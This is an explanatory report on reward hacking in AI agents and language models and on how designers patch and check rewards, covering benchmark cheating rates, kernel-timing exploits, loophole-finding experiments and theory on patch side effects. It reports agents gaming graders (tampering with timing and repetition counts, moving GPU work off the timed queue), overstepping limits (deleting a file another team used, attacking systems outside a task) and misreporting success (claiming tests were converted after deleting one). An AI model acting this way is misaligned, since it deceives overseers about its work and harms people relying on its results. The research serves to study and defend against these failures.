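Speed is harder to grade than correctness because the program being tested can interfere with the measurement. In Thaman's benchmark, tasks to speed up a program had the most exploits overall, and o3 exploited them in 14.5 percent of its runs. The grader ignored any timings the agent reported and measured the speed itself. Even so, one agent reasoned that changing the number of repetitions in the speed test would be simpler than making the program faster.

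Developers have had the same problem with language models that write kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. The reward for a kernel with correct output is usually how many times faster it runs than a reference version, so designers have to protect both the timer and the correctness check.

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write CUDA kernels. The company reported speedups of 10 to 100 times. Outside programmers tested some of the kernels and found that one with a large reported speedup was slower than the reference. Sakana AI acknowledged that its system had exploited the way the evaluation code used memory, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The company strengthened the evaluation and said it would revise its claims.

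CUDA-L1, another project from 2025, used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write faster kernels. A graphics processor can work through several queues of operations at once, but the grader timed only the main queue. Of the 250 kernels from an early version of the model, 82 exploited this by moving work to other queues, which made the average speedup appear to be 18-fold. The researchers changed the grader to wait for every queue to finish before stopping the clock. Other kernels reduced the size of the problem or reused stored results instead of recomputing them.

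CUDA-L1 also added two broader patches. When the reward jumped suddenly, a second language model checked the code for exploits. Rewards were also rescaled and capped so that one implausible speedup couldn't dominate training, though a cap doesn't prevent a kernel that exploits the reward from scoring higher than one that doesn't.

All the specific fixes came after someone saw the exploit, but a designer could have tested for some of these flaws in advance. A kernel that does no work should fail the correctness check, and one with a known running time should be timed correctly even if it uses several queues.

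### Current cheating rates and why nobody can pool them

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker reports how often 20 models cheat on the same set of tasks, and each rate is an average over 25 scenarios. The table shows eight of the models. The figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

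| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. The lowest rates therefore probably depend on a few runs, and the difference between the top two models means little. The difference between 1 and 50 percent is much too large for the small number of runs to explain.

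Gray Swan defines cheating more broadly than exploiting a test. Its definition includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In Faisal's example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

The UK's AI Security Institute used a different definition of cheating when it tested five models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026. It counted attempts, including attempts to look up a solution online or attack a system outside the task. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models cheated. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the same tests, gives rates from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4.

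The tests that produced GPT-5.4's 14.1 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8 percent had different tasks and counted different behavior. The newer model may well cheat less, but comparing the two figures can't show that it does, or that OpenAI had nearly solved the problem.

Tests also differ in whether a model can pass them honestly. NIST describes an experiment in which researchers made benchmark tasks impossible to pass without cheating, and some leading models cheated in most cases. Thaman's tasks, by contrast, all had honest solutions. A high cheating rate on tasks with no honest solution isn't a good estimate of how often a model will cheat on ordinary work.

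Seeing other agents cheat can make an agent much more likely to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated. In large networks, only 2 percent of agents without a cheating neighbor cheated.

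In one of Vaid's experiments, 34 percent of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, so rejection gave limited protection. Designers who let agents share their work may therefore need to remove rejected exploits from the shared record as well as withhold the reward. However, Vaid's agents saw the cheats in their instructions and records, and had no further training on them.

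Reported rates also depend on which tasks or sessions researchers count. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 percent. In one case, an agent said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one it couldn't get to work. Many requests in real sessions give agents little reason to cheat, whereas benchmark designers often choose tasks where cheating is tempting.

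Detection methods also differ. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspection and language-model judges can both be unreliable, and instead plants exploits in command-line tasks so that a program can detect their use. The program can count uses of the planted exploits more reliably, but planting them also changes how many opportunities the agent has to cheat.

An average over all these tests would mostly reflect the choice of tests. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies of language-model evaluation and safety and declined to calculate a pooled effect, because the studies used different benchmarks, judges and assumptions about attackers. To measure a patch's effect, a designer needs to run the same models on the same tasks with and without the patch, and detect exploits the same way both times.

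## Checking whether a patch removed an exploit or moved it

A patch on one feature can succeed by its own measure and still leave a model worse off, because optimization moves to another feature that the reward favors. In the earlier example, a reward model adds 0.01 per token to an answer's quality. Suppose that it also likes a confident tone, and that the model can write an answer D with quality 3, 100 tokens and a tone worth 2.5 points. (This D replaces the short answer D that illustrated penalty rates.)

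| Answer | Quality | Tokens | Bonus for tone | Unpatched score | Score with length removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 100 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 300 | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 10 | 0 | 2.1 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 100 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 |

Without a patch, B wins with 7 points to D's 6.5. If the designer subtracts 0.01 per token, D wins with 5.5 to A's 5. The winning answer is now a third as long, as the designer intended, but its quality has fallen from 4 to 3. The reward included the tone bonus from the start, but it didn't change the winner while B's length bonus outweighed it.

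Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. It can happen when a reward favors several unwanted features, and a confident tone is a realistic example. They cite Leng and colleagues (2025), who found that reward models scored the same answer higher when the researchers appended a higher stated confidence. Zhiheng Li and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect in image classifiers, which relied more on one misleading cue after being trained to ignore another.

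### Test answers and the trained model's answers

A designer who tested the patch on A, B and C would see only an improvement, because the unpatched reward puts A and B in the wrong order and the patched reward ranks all three pairs correctly. Adding D to the test might still not reveal the problem. Both rewards then rank four of the six pairs correctly, because the patch corrects the order of A and B but reverses the correct order of B and D.

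Designers usually measure a bias and test its patch on a fixed collection of test answers, which Lamparth and colleagues call the audit distribution. This may be benchmark answers from many models or the preference data behind the reward model. But the patch's effect on the policy-induced distribution, the answers a model writes after training on the reward, is what matters.

To find out, a designer trains one model on the unpatched reward and another on the patched reward, from the same starting point, and compares their answers. Two kinds of difference matter:

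- ΔJ is the patched model's average true reward minus the unpatched model's.
- Δⱼ is the same difference for an unwanted feature j that the patch didn't target, such as confidence.

In the example, ΔJ is −1 and the difference for tone is +2.5. The outcome depends on both.

| True reward | Other unwanted features unchanged | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with side effects |
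| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A feature counts as unwanted here if it gives no further information about the true reward once the prompt and the other features are known. Length is often partly useful by this definition, and the classification doesn't count a shift of optimization onto a partly useful feature as substitution. Lamparth and colleagues therefore regard their classification as conservative, and more likely to miss a substitution than to falsely report one.

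A patch labeled "no effect" may still lead the model to write quite different answers, with the average true reward and the measured features unchanged. Lamparth and colleagues recommend also reporting the KL divergence between the two trained models. A divergence of zero means that the patch did not change the model.

Which outcome in the table a patch produces can also depend on the audit data. The designer often estimates the size of a bias from test answers and then subtracts that amount from the reward, so a different test set produces a different patch. Lamparth and colleagues simulated a reward that fell with length among short answers and rose with length among longer ones. They patched this reward twice, using the same starting model and method but different test answers. When the test answers were centered on an average length, the estimated effect of length was 1.0, and subtracting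 it led to harmful substitution. When the test answers were mostly short, the estimate was −1.4, so the patch added a reward for length, and the outcome was success with side effects.

### Why fixed test answers can't settle the question

Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score on the audit distribution can separate success, success with side effects, substitution and overcorrection. Let P be the unpatched reward, P′ the patched reward, R the true reward and f the list of features. The theorem covers every score

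B(P, P′, R, f),

as long as it depends only on the values that these quantities take together on the audit answers. Ranking accuracy, correlation with length and any combination of such measures are all included. Knowing the true reward of every test answer doesn't help.

The test can't show whether a patch will raise or lower quality because its calculation leaves out the reference model, where training starts. In the example, the patch raises quality from 4 to 5 for a model that never writes D, but lowers it to 3 for a model that can write D. The reward, the patch and the test are identical in both cases, so the test gives the same result.

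The proof makes this precise with four reference models.

1. Each answer has three numerical features, which can be thought of as length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone. The proxy is length + confidence + quality, and the patch removes length from it.
2. In the audit answers, the three features vary independently, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Every test on these answers shows that the patch removed the reward for length and left the other two parts alone.
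3. The features have the same averages and variances in each reference model's answers, but their correlations differ. One model's longer answers tend to be better, for example, and another's tend to be worse.
4. Training with a KL penalty of strength β multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. With normally distributed features, a reward of one point per unit of length raises average length by 1/β. It also raises the average of any other feature by that feature's correlation with length, divided by β.
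5. Removing the reward for length undoes these changes. If ρ is the correlation between length and confidence and σ the correlation between length and quality, confidence changes by −ρ/β and true reward by −σ/β.

With β equal to 1, the four reference models give the following results. The third row uses 0.25 for σ, but the proof allows any small positive number.

| ρ (length and confidence) | σ (length and quality) | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
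|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with side effects |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The substitution row is odd because confidence falls. The formal definition counts any change in another unwanted feature, up or down. Setting ρ to −0.5 would make confidence rise by the same amount with the same loss of quality, so the proof doesn't depend on the direction of the change. But the loss of quality in that row comes from the correlation between length and quality, not from the change in confidence. The label "harmful substitution" therefore means only that another unwanted feature changed and quality fell. A designer would need a further experiment to find out whether one caused the other.

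All four reference models in the theorem differ from the audit distribution, so the theorem doesn't cover a designer who draws the test answers from the reference model itself and knows β. That designer can weight each answer by e^(reward/β) to estimate what the trained model would write. This works badly when training favors answers that the reference model seldom produces. Suppose the reference model writes a certain kind of answer once in 10,000 times, and its reward is 10β higher than that of all other answers. After training, that kind makes up about 69 percent of answers, but a sample of 1,000 test answers has a 90 percent chance of containing none.

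### What extra measurements are enough

A second theorem states what a designer has to add. If the available data also include the answers of both trained models, the designer can calculate ΔJ and every Δⱼ, and

outcome = the cell of the table given by the sign of ΔJ and whether any Δⱼ differs from zero.

The proof is short because Lamparth and colleagues defined the outcomes by these same quantities. The theorem is useful mainly as a list of what to measure, and it depends on several assumptions:

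- Training finds the best policy for the reward and KL penalty, and each task is a single answer to a prompt.
- Rewards and features have finite limits over everything the reference model can write. (In the proof, the researchers cut off the normal distributions at a distant bound.)
- No feature is a copy or a fixed combination of the others, and each can vary while the others stay the same. A count of exclamation marks strains this condition, because a very short answer has no room for many.
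- The designer knows which features are unwanted and can measure the true reward.

Designers use a proxy because the true reward is difficult to measure, so the last assumption is the hardest to meet. In practice they have to use a limited sample of human judgments or an independent test.

The same measurements work for direct preference optimization (DPO), because the classification needs only the two trained models, not an explicit reward. For DPO, the impossibility proof covers corrections that a designer applies to a trained model's implicit reward, but not methods that change the DPO formula and retrain, such as Park and colleagues' length penalty. Lamparth and colleagues expect the same limitation for those methods but have not proved it.

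Ranking tests also miss changes of scale. Multiplying every reward by 2 leaves all rankings the same, but under a KL penalty it has the same effect as halving β, so the model moves further from its starting point. A patch usually changes the scale as a side effect. In the example, the standard deviation of the four scores falls from 1.94 to 1.34, which is equivalent to making the KL penalty about 45 percent stronger. A worse result after patching may therefore come partly from weaker optimization. GRPO avoids this problem when it divides by the group's standard deviation, because a uniform change of scale then cancels out.

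### How well fixed tests predict training results

Audit scores can still help predict training results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) compared reward-model tests with human preferences among the resulting trained models and found a correlation of 77 percent. A designer with ten candidate patches could sensibly use such a test to choose three for training.

A reward model's accuracy doesn't predict policy quality well enough for accuracy tests to replace training. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that more accurate reward models generally led to better policies, but that models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different ones. Lamparth and colleagues report that the study used ten reward models with different amounts of error in their training labels. The rank correlation between accuracy and the quality of the result was 0.75 for best-of-n selection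 and 0.61 for the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. Adding more test answers per prompt raised the correlation by only about 0.05.

Fixed tests can also miss improvements. In an experiment by Lingfeng Shen and colleagues (2023), extra training changed a reward model's accuracy by at most one point, but human raters judged the resulting policy useful more often, 57.8 percent of the time compared with 50.9 percent. That result comes from a single run.

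*RewardBench 2* (2025) shows how much the reference model matters. Reward models built on a different base model from the policy, or trained on different prompts, did well on the benchmark and in best-of-n selection but lagged behind in PPO. Among four reward models that matched the policy, benchmark scores ranged from 60.0 to 68.7, but average results after PPO differed by less than a point.

### Thirty published patches

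Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning and found that none had reported enough to establish success.

| Evidence | Works |
|---|---|
| True reward fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| True reward rose, but without the necessary measurements of other features | 12 |
| No separate measurement of the patch's effect on true reward under optimization | 13 |

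For two of the five works in the first row, the decline appeared only in Lamparth and colleagues' re-test of post-hoc calibration and a method Fein had co-developed. The other three works included results showing a decline. For example, Bu and colleagues balanced the preference data by length. After PPO, GPT-4o preferred the patched policy in 25 percent of comparisons and the unpatched one in 45 percent. The patched policy's answers averaged 125 tokens, compared with 198 before reinforcement learning, so the patch probably overcorrected. But without measurements of other features, nobody can tell overcorrection from substitution in any of the five works.

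Of the 12 works with gains, only three tracked any feature of the trained models' answers beyond their main results. One of these, CROME (2026), trains a reward model on artificial pairs of answers. Its length-controlled win rate was 59.9 percent, against 52.4 percent for an unpatched reward model. In best-of-n selection, it also increased refusals of harmless requests by 0.1 to 0.7 points at every value of n. This increase might be a small side effect or only noise, but other researchers can look into it because it was measured. None of the 30 works measured confidence in the trained models' answers.

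The third group includes Papadatos and Freedman's 2024 patch for sycophancy. They trained a simple detector on a reward model's internal activity and subtracted its output from the reward. With one of their reward models, flattering feedback increased with n before the patch and decreased with n after it. This is good evidence that the patch affected its target under optimization, but they didn't report the quality of the chosen answers.

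Many of the 30 patches in the survey may have worked, since missing evidence of success isn't evidence of failure. Even the five works with a decline weren't failures throughout, since Fein's method raised win rates for four of the five reward models in the re-test. Few researchers had reason to make the measurements the standard requires before anyone proposed it. The survey also counts success with side effects as unproven success, though some designers would be content with it.

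Some of the classifications are also debatable. The survey puts Fu and colleagues' smooth bound on the reward in the third group because their patch was meant to stabilize training rather than address length. But they did compare patched policies with an unpatched one and found a large difference in win rate, so a more generous reader might move the patch to the second group, though it still wouldn't count as certified.

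### A procedure for checking a patch

Lamparth and colleagues turn their results into recommendations, which a designer can carry out in this order:

1. Run a short optimization against both the patched and the unpatched reward, starting from the same model.
2. Measure true reward and a panel of untargeted features in the answers from both runs.
3. Record the standard deviation of the reward on a fixed set of answers, before and after the patch.
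4. Repeat the comparison with a second reference model from a different family.
5. Vary the strength of the patch, especially if the full patch didn't improve true reward.

The short run can use best-of-n selection, PPO or GRPO. Best-of-n takes the least compute, but it doesn't account for the scale of the reward, and the *RewardBench 2* results show that a reward model can do well in best-of-n and worse in PPO. It makes sense to discard bad patches with best-of-n and then train with the rest. The designer should test the reward on answers to the same prompt, because training compares those answers. Post-hoc calibration, for example, reduced the reward's correlation with length across prompts but often increased it among answers to the same prompt.

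Where correct answers are available, the designer can check the reward on everything the policy writes during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) did this for a reward based on a language model's judgments, logging all 25,600 answers from each run and comparing their rewards with an answer key that the judge had not seen. The average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, and the gap between them stayed flat as the policy changed. This is much stronger evidence than accuracy on a fixed benchmark, but it covers only tasks with checkable answers.

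For open-ended tasks, the designer needs a judge that doesn't share the reward's instructions or criteria, because a judge that does will tend to approve of the same exploits. The choice of test matters too, since testing only with multiple-choice questions would have missed the harm in the GRPO experiment with a length penalty.

The panel should include at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and formatting, hedging and refusals are sensible additions. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) shows why a wide panel is useful even before any policy is trained. The researchers reweighted preference pairs to make a reward model less dependent on style. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on hard pairs, where style favors the worse answer. But it fell by about 44 points on the easy pairs of a test for unnecessary refusals, because the new weights reduced the influence of examples in which a long, helpful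 answer beat a short refusal. A second version, which also took results in separate subject areas into account, gained 10.2 points on hard pairs without such a large regression.

Several tools can suggest features for the panel. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses a language model to change one feature of an answer, such as length or vagueness, and then checks how the reward changes. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes biases that may explain a reward model's choices. It then rewrites bad answers to include a suspected bias and retrains the reward model to reject them. This retraining is itself a patch, so it needs the same checks.

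Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) ran an automated search for biases in the reward model from the GRPO experiment. Of 17 candidate features, the reward model favored ten that a stronger judge disfavored, including an invented quotation from a named official and triple spaces between words, which few designers would have anticipated. The search didn't cover stated confidence, the feature that rose in the GRPO experiment. A policy may also never learn to exploit a bias in its reward model, so the designer still has to check the trained model's answers and measure the features that the search found.

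The first theorem holds because the same patch can help one model and harm another, so the designer can check the patch with two reference models. For the same reason, the designer can build the patch twice from different sets of audit data, such as one labeled by people and one labeled by a language model, and see whether the outcome changes.

If a patch lowers true reward, varying its strength helps explain why. If a weaker version does better than no patch, the full patch was too strong. For example, when A, B and C are the only available answers, C wins at a penalty of 0.05 per token, but sweeping the penalty would reveal the lower rates at which A wins.

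If the patch doesn't help at any strength, Lamparth and colleagues conclude that it removed something useful along with the bias. Answer D shows another possible explanation. With D available, B wins at penalty rates below 0.0025, D wins from there to about 0.049, and C wins above that, so quality falls from 4 to 3 to 2 as the rate rises. A never wins. Length has no value of its own in this example. The penalty fails because the reward still includes the bonus for tone, which the designer would discover only by measuring tone.

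In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), researchers trained a model on the scores of a frozen critic, a network that estimates how good an answer is, after correcting the scores for bias. The strength of the correction affected the direction of the policy's drift as well as its size. The setting with the best accuracy also changed the length of the answers, so the researchers couldn't tell what the model had learned. When they reduced the score to a yes-or-no decision, accuracy peaked lower, but three runs continued for more than 300 steps without drifting.

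The full procedure takes many training runs. Testing no patch and three patch strengths on two reference models, with four random seeds each, takes 32. Repeated runs are necessary because even two models trained on the same reward will differ slightly. Lamparth and colleagues treat a difference as zero if it lies within the margin of error, usually at 95 percent confidence. With ten independent features and no real changes, this rule still gives at least one false alarm about 40 percent of the time. They accept the extra false alarms to miss fewer substitutions, and a designer can repeat the measurement for any feature that triggers an alarm.

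### What the check can miss

The biggest gap in these checks is features that nobody measures. A designer who checks length, confidence and sycophancy can establish that optimization didn't move onto those features, but not that it didn't move at all. *Unlocking the Critic* describes a model whose accuracy declined during training while the usual warning signs hardly changed. Word-for-word repetition stayed at or below 1 percent, entropy (a measure of how varied the model's choices are) went only from 0.322 at the peak to 0.314 at the end, and the average score stayed close to the share of problems the model solved. Restatement in the answers tracked the decline and rose well before the model lost its gains, but the researchers identified it as a warning sign only after studying the failure.

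Measuring true reward provides some protection, because a harmful substitution lowers it even when the panel doesn't include the responsible feature. The designer would then know that the patch had failed, but might mistake substitution for overcorrection and weaken the patch. If the true-reward test also misses the harm, the patch will appear to have worked.

Averages can also hide changes. If a patch makes a model more confident on hard questions and less confident on easy ones, its average confidence may stay the same while its answers become more misleading. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this limit but consider it less serious for length, confidence and sycophancy, because the known biases in these features mostly show up in the average. Measuring confidence separately on easy and hard prompts would catch this case.

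A short run may also end before the model finds the exploit. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers planted four biases in a language-model judge, so they knew what a policy could exploit. The biases favored certain words, formatting, tone and self-praise. They tested each bias on two datasets. Self-praise did the most damage on medical questions, where the policy scored 36.1 on a health benchmark, compared with 47.4 after training without a planted bias. But in two of the eight combinations, the policy never exploited the bias. The researchers suspect that the behavior was too rare in the model's answers and that much longer training might have produced it.

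## Patching repeatedly while optimization continues

A patch that passes every check at one point in training can still fail later, because the policy keeps changing. Designers usually respond with another patch. This process converges if the exploits eventually run out or stop being worth using. In older cases, two patches were enough for Ofria's organisms, but the carbon project ended with its energy model still broken. Two recent experiments repeated the patching cycle systematically, with very different results.

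### A hundred rounds of written rules

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) introduces SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems in fields such as finance, healthcare and immigration. A loophole here is a plan that obeys the written rules but defeats their purpose. For 32 of the systems, the researchers took real regulations and removed amendments that had closed known loopholes. Another 20 were invented regulations with planted loopholes, and the last 20 retold the invented regulations in fictional worlds.

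The policy, the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B, read the regulation, the scoring rules and all the patches so far, then wrote a plan. Its instructions didn't mention loopholes. A second language model translated the plan into actions from a fixed list, worked out their consequences and calculated a score. After each round, the scoring rules stayed the same, but a new written rule prohibited each successful loophole, and later plans that broke such a rule earned nothing.

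For 61.25 percent of the real amendments, training on the historical systems produced a plan that the amendment would have stopped. One-pass sampling, which gave the original model the same number of attempts but showed it no new patches, did so for 53.75 percent. The original model could therefore already find most of these loopholes, and it may have read about some of them, since they are public. The table shows the percentage of known loopholes that each method found.

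| Method | Historical | Invented | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass sampling | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| Prompting with the growing list of patches | 42.81 | 46.46 | 50.92 |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |

Reinforcement learning did best only on the historical systems. One-pass sampling found 16 points more in the fictional systems than in the invented ones, although the two differed only in their story, and a lead of 7.5 points is small compared with that gap.

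There is better evidence that training taught a general skill. Models trained only on the historical systems did better on the other two sets than models trained on those sets directly, and the best saved version led by more than 15 points on both. If this holds elsewhere, patching the exploits in one environment doesn't remove what the policy learned by finding them.

Liu and colleagues also tried multiplying every penalty in the scoring rules by up to 20. This delayed the first successful loophole but barely reduced the share of loopholes the policy eventually found. The reward calculation may partly explain this. A plan that broke no patch earned 0.5, or 1 if it beat the best score so far, plus up to 1 more for its rank within the group. The size of the gap between scores doesn't affect the reward, so a larger penalty has an effect only if it changes the order of the plans or stops one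 from setting a record, and it never changes the score of a plan that incurs no penalty.

The measure also counts a loophole as found even if the policy used it only once, so a larger penalty could have made the policy use loopholes much less often without changing this figure. The experiment shows that penalties didn't prevent discovery, but a designer would also want to know how often the policy used each loophole afterward.

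Other restraints did little better. With no defense in place, the policy found 70 percent of the known loopholes in three of the historical systems. The most effective measure, making the policy's writing less random, reduced this to 57 percent. A KL penalty made only a marginal difference.

The researchers then extended training from 10 rounds to 100 on five historical systems. Scores mostly peaked early, but the number of loopholes was still rising at the end. Many later plans scored lower and reused the mechanisms of earlier ones, reworded to comply with the newest patch. Liu and colleagues blame the patches, many of which prohibited the visible form of an exploit but left its mechanism intact. The growing total therefore probably counts some flaws more than once. The lower scores suggest that patching reduced the reward from exploits without eliminating them.

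Real regulators have also needed several rounds of patches. In a system based on US rules for generic drugs, the first patch matched a limit that Congress enacted in 2003, and the next ones matched a restriction from a 2013 Supreme Court decision. Later patches resembled bills that Congress hasn't passed.

The process may have failed to converge partly because a language model wrote the patches. The researchers didn't test whether legal experts would have written better ones. The simulator and the judge that matched plans to amendments were language models too. The judge agreed with human decisions on 93 of 100 pairs, and human annotators accepted about 90 percent of the actions that the simulator inferred from the plans. Over a long run, these models' errors could still produce some loopholes that would not work in reality.

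### Repairing the score from comparisons

The method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, called Preference-Based Reward Repair, changes the score itself. The designer supplies a flawed proxy reward and a reference policy, which might imitate a few human demonstrations. The method then repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Collect examples of its behavior and of the reference policy's behavior.
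3. Ask a person which example in each pair is better.
4. Learn a correction, g, from all the comparisons so far, and use

repaired reward = original proxy + g

in the next round. The correction can be different for every step that the agent takes, so it can lower the reward for one bad maneuver and leave everything else alone.

When a person's preference between two policies contradicts the proxy reward, it doesn't show which policy's score is wrong. In one test, the proxy rewarded the average speed of traffic, and self-driving cars learned to block a highway on-ramp so that nobody could merge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the proxy gives 90 points to blocking the ramp and 70 to ordinary driving, and a person prefers ordinary driving. The correction could raise ordinary driving to 95 or lower blocking to 65. Suppose also that a better way to drive, which nobody has compared yet, earns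 85. It would rank last if the correction raised ordinary driving, but first if the correction lowered blocking.

When the proxy ranks a pair of examples differently from the person, the method therefore penalizes large corrections to the preferred example's score, so that it tends to lower the rejected example's score instead. When the rankings match, it penalizes corrections to either score. Both penalties fade over the rounds, in case the original proxy was wrong in some other way.

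If training produces the same policy twice in a row, that policy is guaranteed to do at least as well as the reference policy under the true reward. The argument depends on regret, which is how much lower an example's reward is than that of the best possible behavior.

1. The policy is unchanged, so the person has already compared its behavior with the reference policy's, and the repaired reward agrees with those comparisons.
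2. The policy is the best one under the repaired reward, so its behavior has zero regret by that measure. No example from the reference policy can have less.
3. The person therefore never preferred a reference example to one of the policy's. If the person judges by true regret, the policy's average true reward must be at least as high as the reference policy's.

If the process settles, this guarantees that the final policy does at least as well as the reference policy. It doesn't prove that the process will settle, and if the reference policy is poor, the final policy may still be poor. By Skalse and colleagues' strict definition, the repaired reward is then unhackable, but only when the choice is between those two policies.

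The assumptions are also demanding. The person must compare every example from one policy with every example from the other, make no mistakes and judge by regret. Training must find the best policy each time, and the repaired reward must fit every comparison. The researchers doubt that people judge long examples by regret. Their experiments didn't use regret either. A program that knew the true reward made the choices according to total reward, with some random error. A variant with more exploration has a separate guarantee that its total loss grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, but the experiments didn't use that variant.

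Besides the traffic simulator, the researchers used simulations of pandemic lockdowns and insulin treatment, and a small grid world where an agent waters tomatoes. In all four, the method still matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, within the number of comparisons allowed. After two repairs it was already well ahead in every environment except traffic, where it tied with one alternative. The final policies outperformed their reference policies, and the method kept its advantage even when the reference policy was random. Each result is an average of only three runs.

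The researchers then trained on the repaired rewards for longer than they had during the repairs. Performance held or improved in the traffic and pandemic simulations, but in the insulin simulation it eventually got worse. Even a successful repair may therefore stop working once optimization goes much further than it had when the designer collected the comparisons.

The contrast with SocioHack makes sense. Reward repair used a judge with access to the true reward to lower the score of the bad behavior. SocioHack added prohibitions, but the scoring rules still rewarded any version of the exploit that got around them.

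### Predicting the response to a patch

Designers who patch repeatedly want to know in advance whether the next patch will work. Reflection AI found that how often a behavior occurs before reinforcement learning partly predicts how often it occurs afterward. Predictions were more accurate when the company also measured the behavior's selective advantage, which is how far its reward exceeds that of the alternatives, measured in standard deviations within a group of answers.

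The company borrowed an equation from population genetics to predict how a behavior's log-odds change. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the behavior occurs and the probability that it doesn't. In the simplest equation of this kind, they rise at each step by a constant times the behavior's advantage. An exploit that appears in 0.1 percent of answers has log-odds of about −6.9. If they rise by 0.05 per step, the exploit reaches half of all answers after about 138 steps. A patch that halves the advantage only delays this to about 276 steps. The exploit declines only if the patch makes the advantage negative.

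Reflection AI's equation predicted whether a misbehavior would grow or shrink under different rewards, using measurements from before reinforcement learning and a constant fitted to a single run. Designers could use such predictions to avoid some patches that would fail. But the equation covers only behaviors that somebody has thought to measure.

*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) tracked how a policy responds to one edit over time. The study raised the reward for two formatting features by 4 points each and compared the results with control runs at three KL penalty strengths. Each of the 18 runs lasted 400 steps. Formatting increased quickly and then leveled off.

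In theory, the final change should be inversely proportional to the strength of the KL penalty, β, as in the proof about fixed tests. Quadrupling the penalty should then reduce the change to a quarter, but the fitted trend implies a reduction only to about half. The change also leveled off below the predicted amount. The researchers suspect that something else in training acts like an additional KL penalty. In a separate test, they found this extra restraint when the reward for a feature rose but not when it fell, so the theory may be more accurate for patches that remove a reward.

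A policy's response to a single edit seems to settle, at least for formatting. This doesn't guarantee that repeated patching will converge, because a policy that has stopped responding to one patch may discover a different exploit.

### Stronger learners and a general tendency to seek reward

How long a patch lasts also depends on how capable the agent is. In 2022, Pan and colleagues studied reward hacking in the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulations and found that more capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In some cases the true reward dropped abruptly once capability passed a threshold. A designer who had tested a patch only on agents below that threshold would have had little warning of the drop.

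Researchers have more recently studied whether training can also give a model a general tendency to seek reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward hacking doesn't always involve such beliefs, because a model may have learned a narrow habit, such as skipping difficult tests, without reasoning about the grader.

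A patch that stops a narrow habit from earning reward should eventually remove the habit. But it only gives a reward-seeking model new information about what earns reward, which the model may use to find another exploit. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehavior may change such a model's beliefs about the grader without changing its preferences.

They measured reward-seeking by changing what models believed. For example, they trained one copy of a model on invented articles and papers in which the grader rewards one style of writing loops in code and the developer prefers another. A second copy read the reverse. The measure, called the grader gap, is

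share of the first style in copy 1 − share of the first style in copy 2.

If the first copy uses the first style 70 percent of the time and the second copy uses it 30 percent of the time, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favor. Changing only the model's belief about the grader would have made the result ambiguous, because the model might infer that users like the same style and use it to please them.

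The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. The grader gap generally grew from the early versions to the late ones. Gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed comparatively flat and near zero. The late version's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test, it could finish a coding task only by using a tool it had promised not to use.

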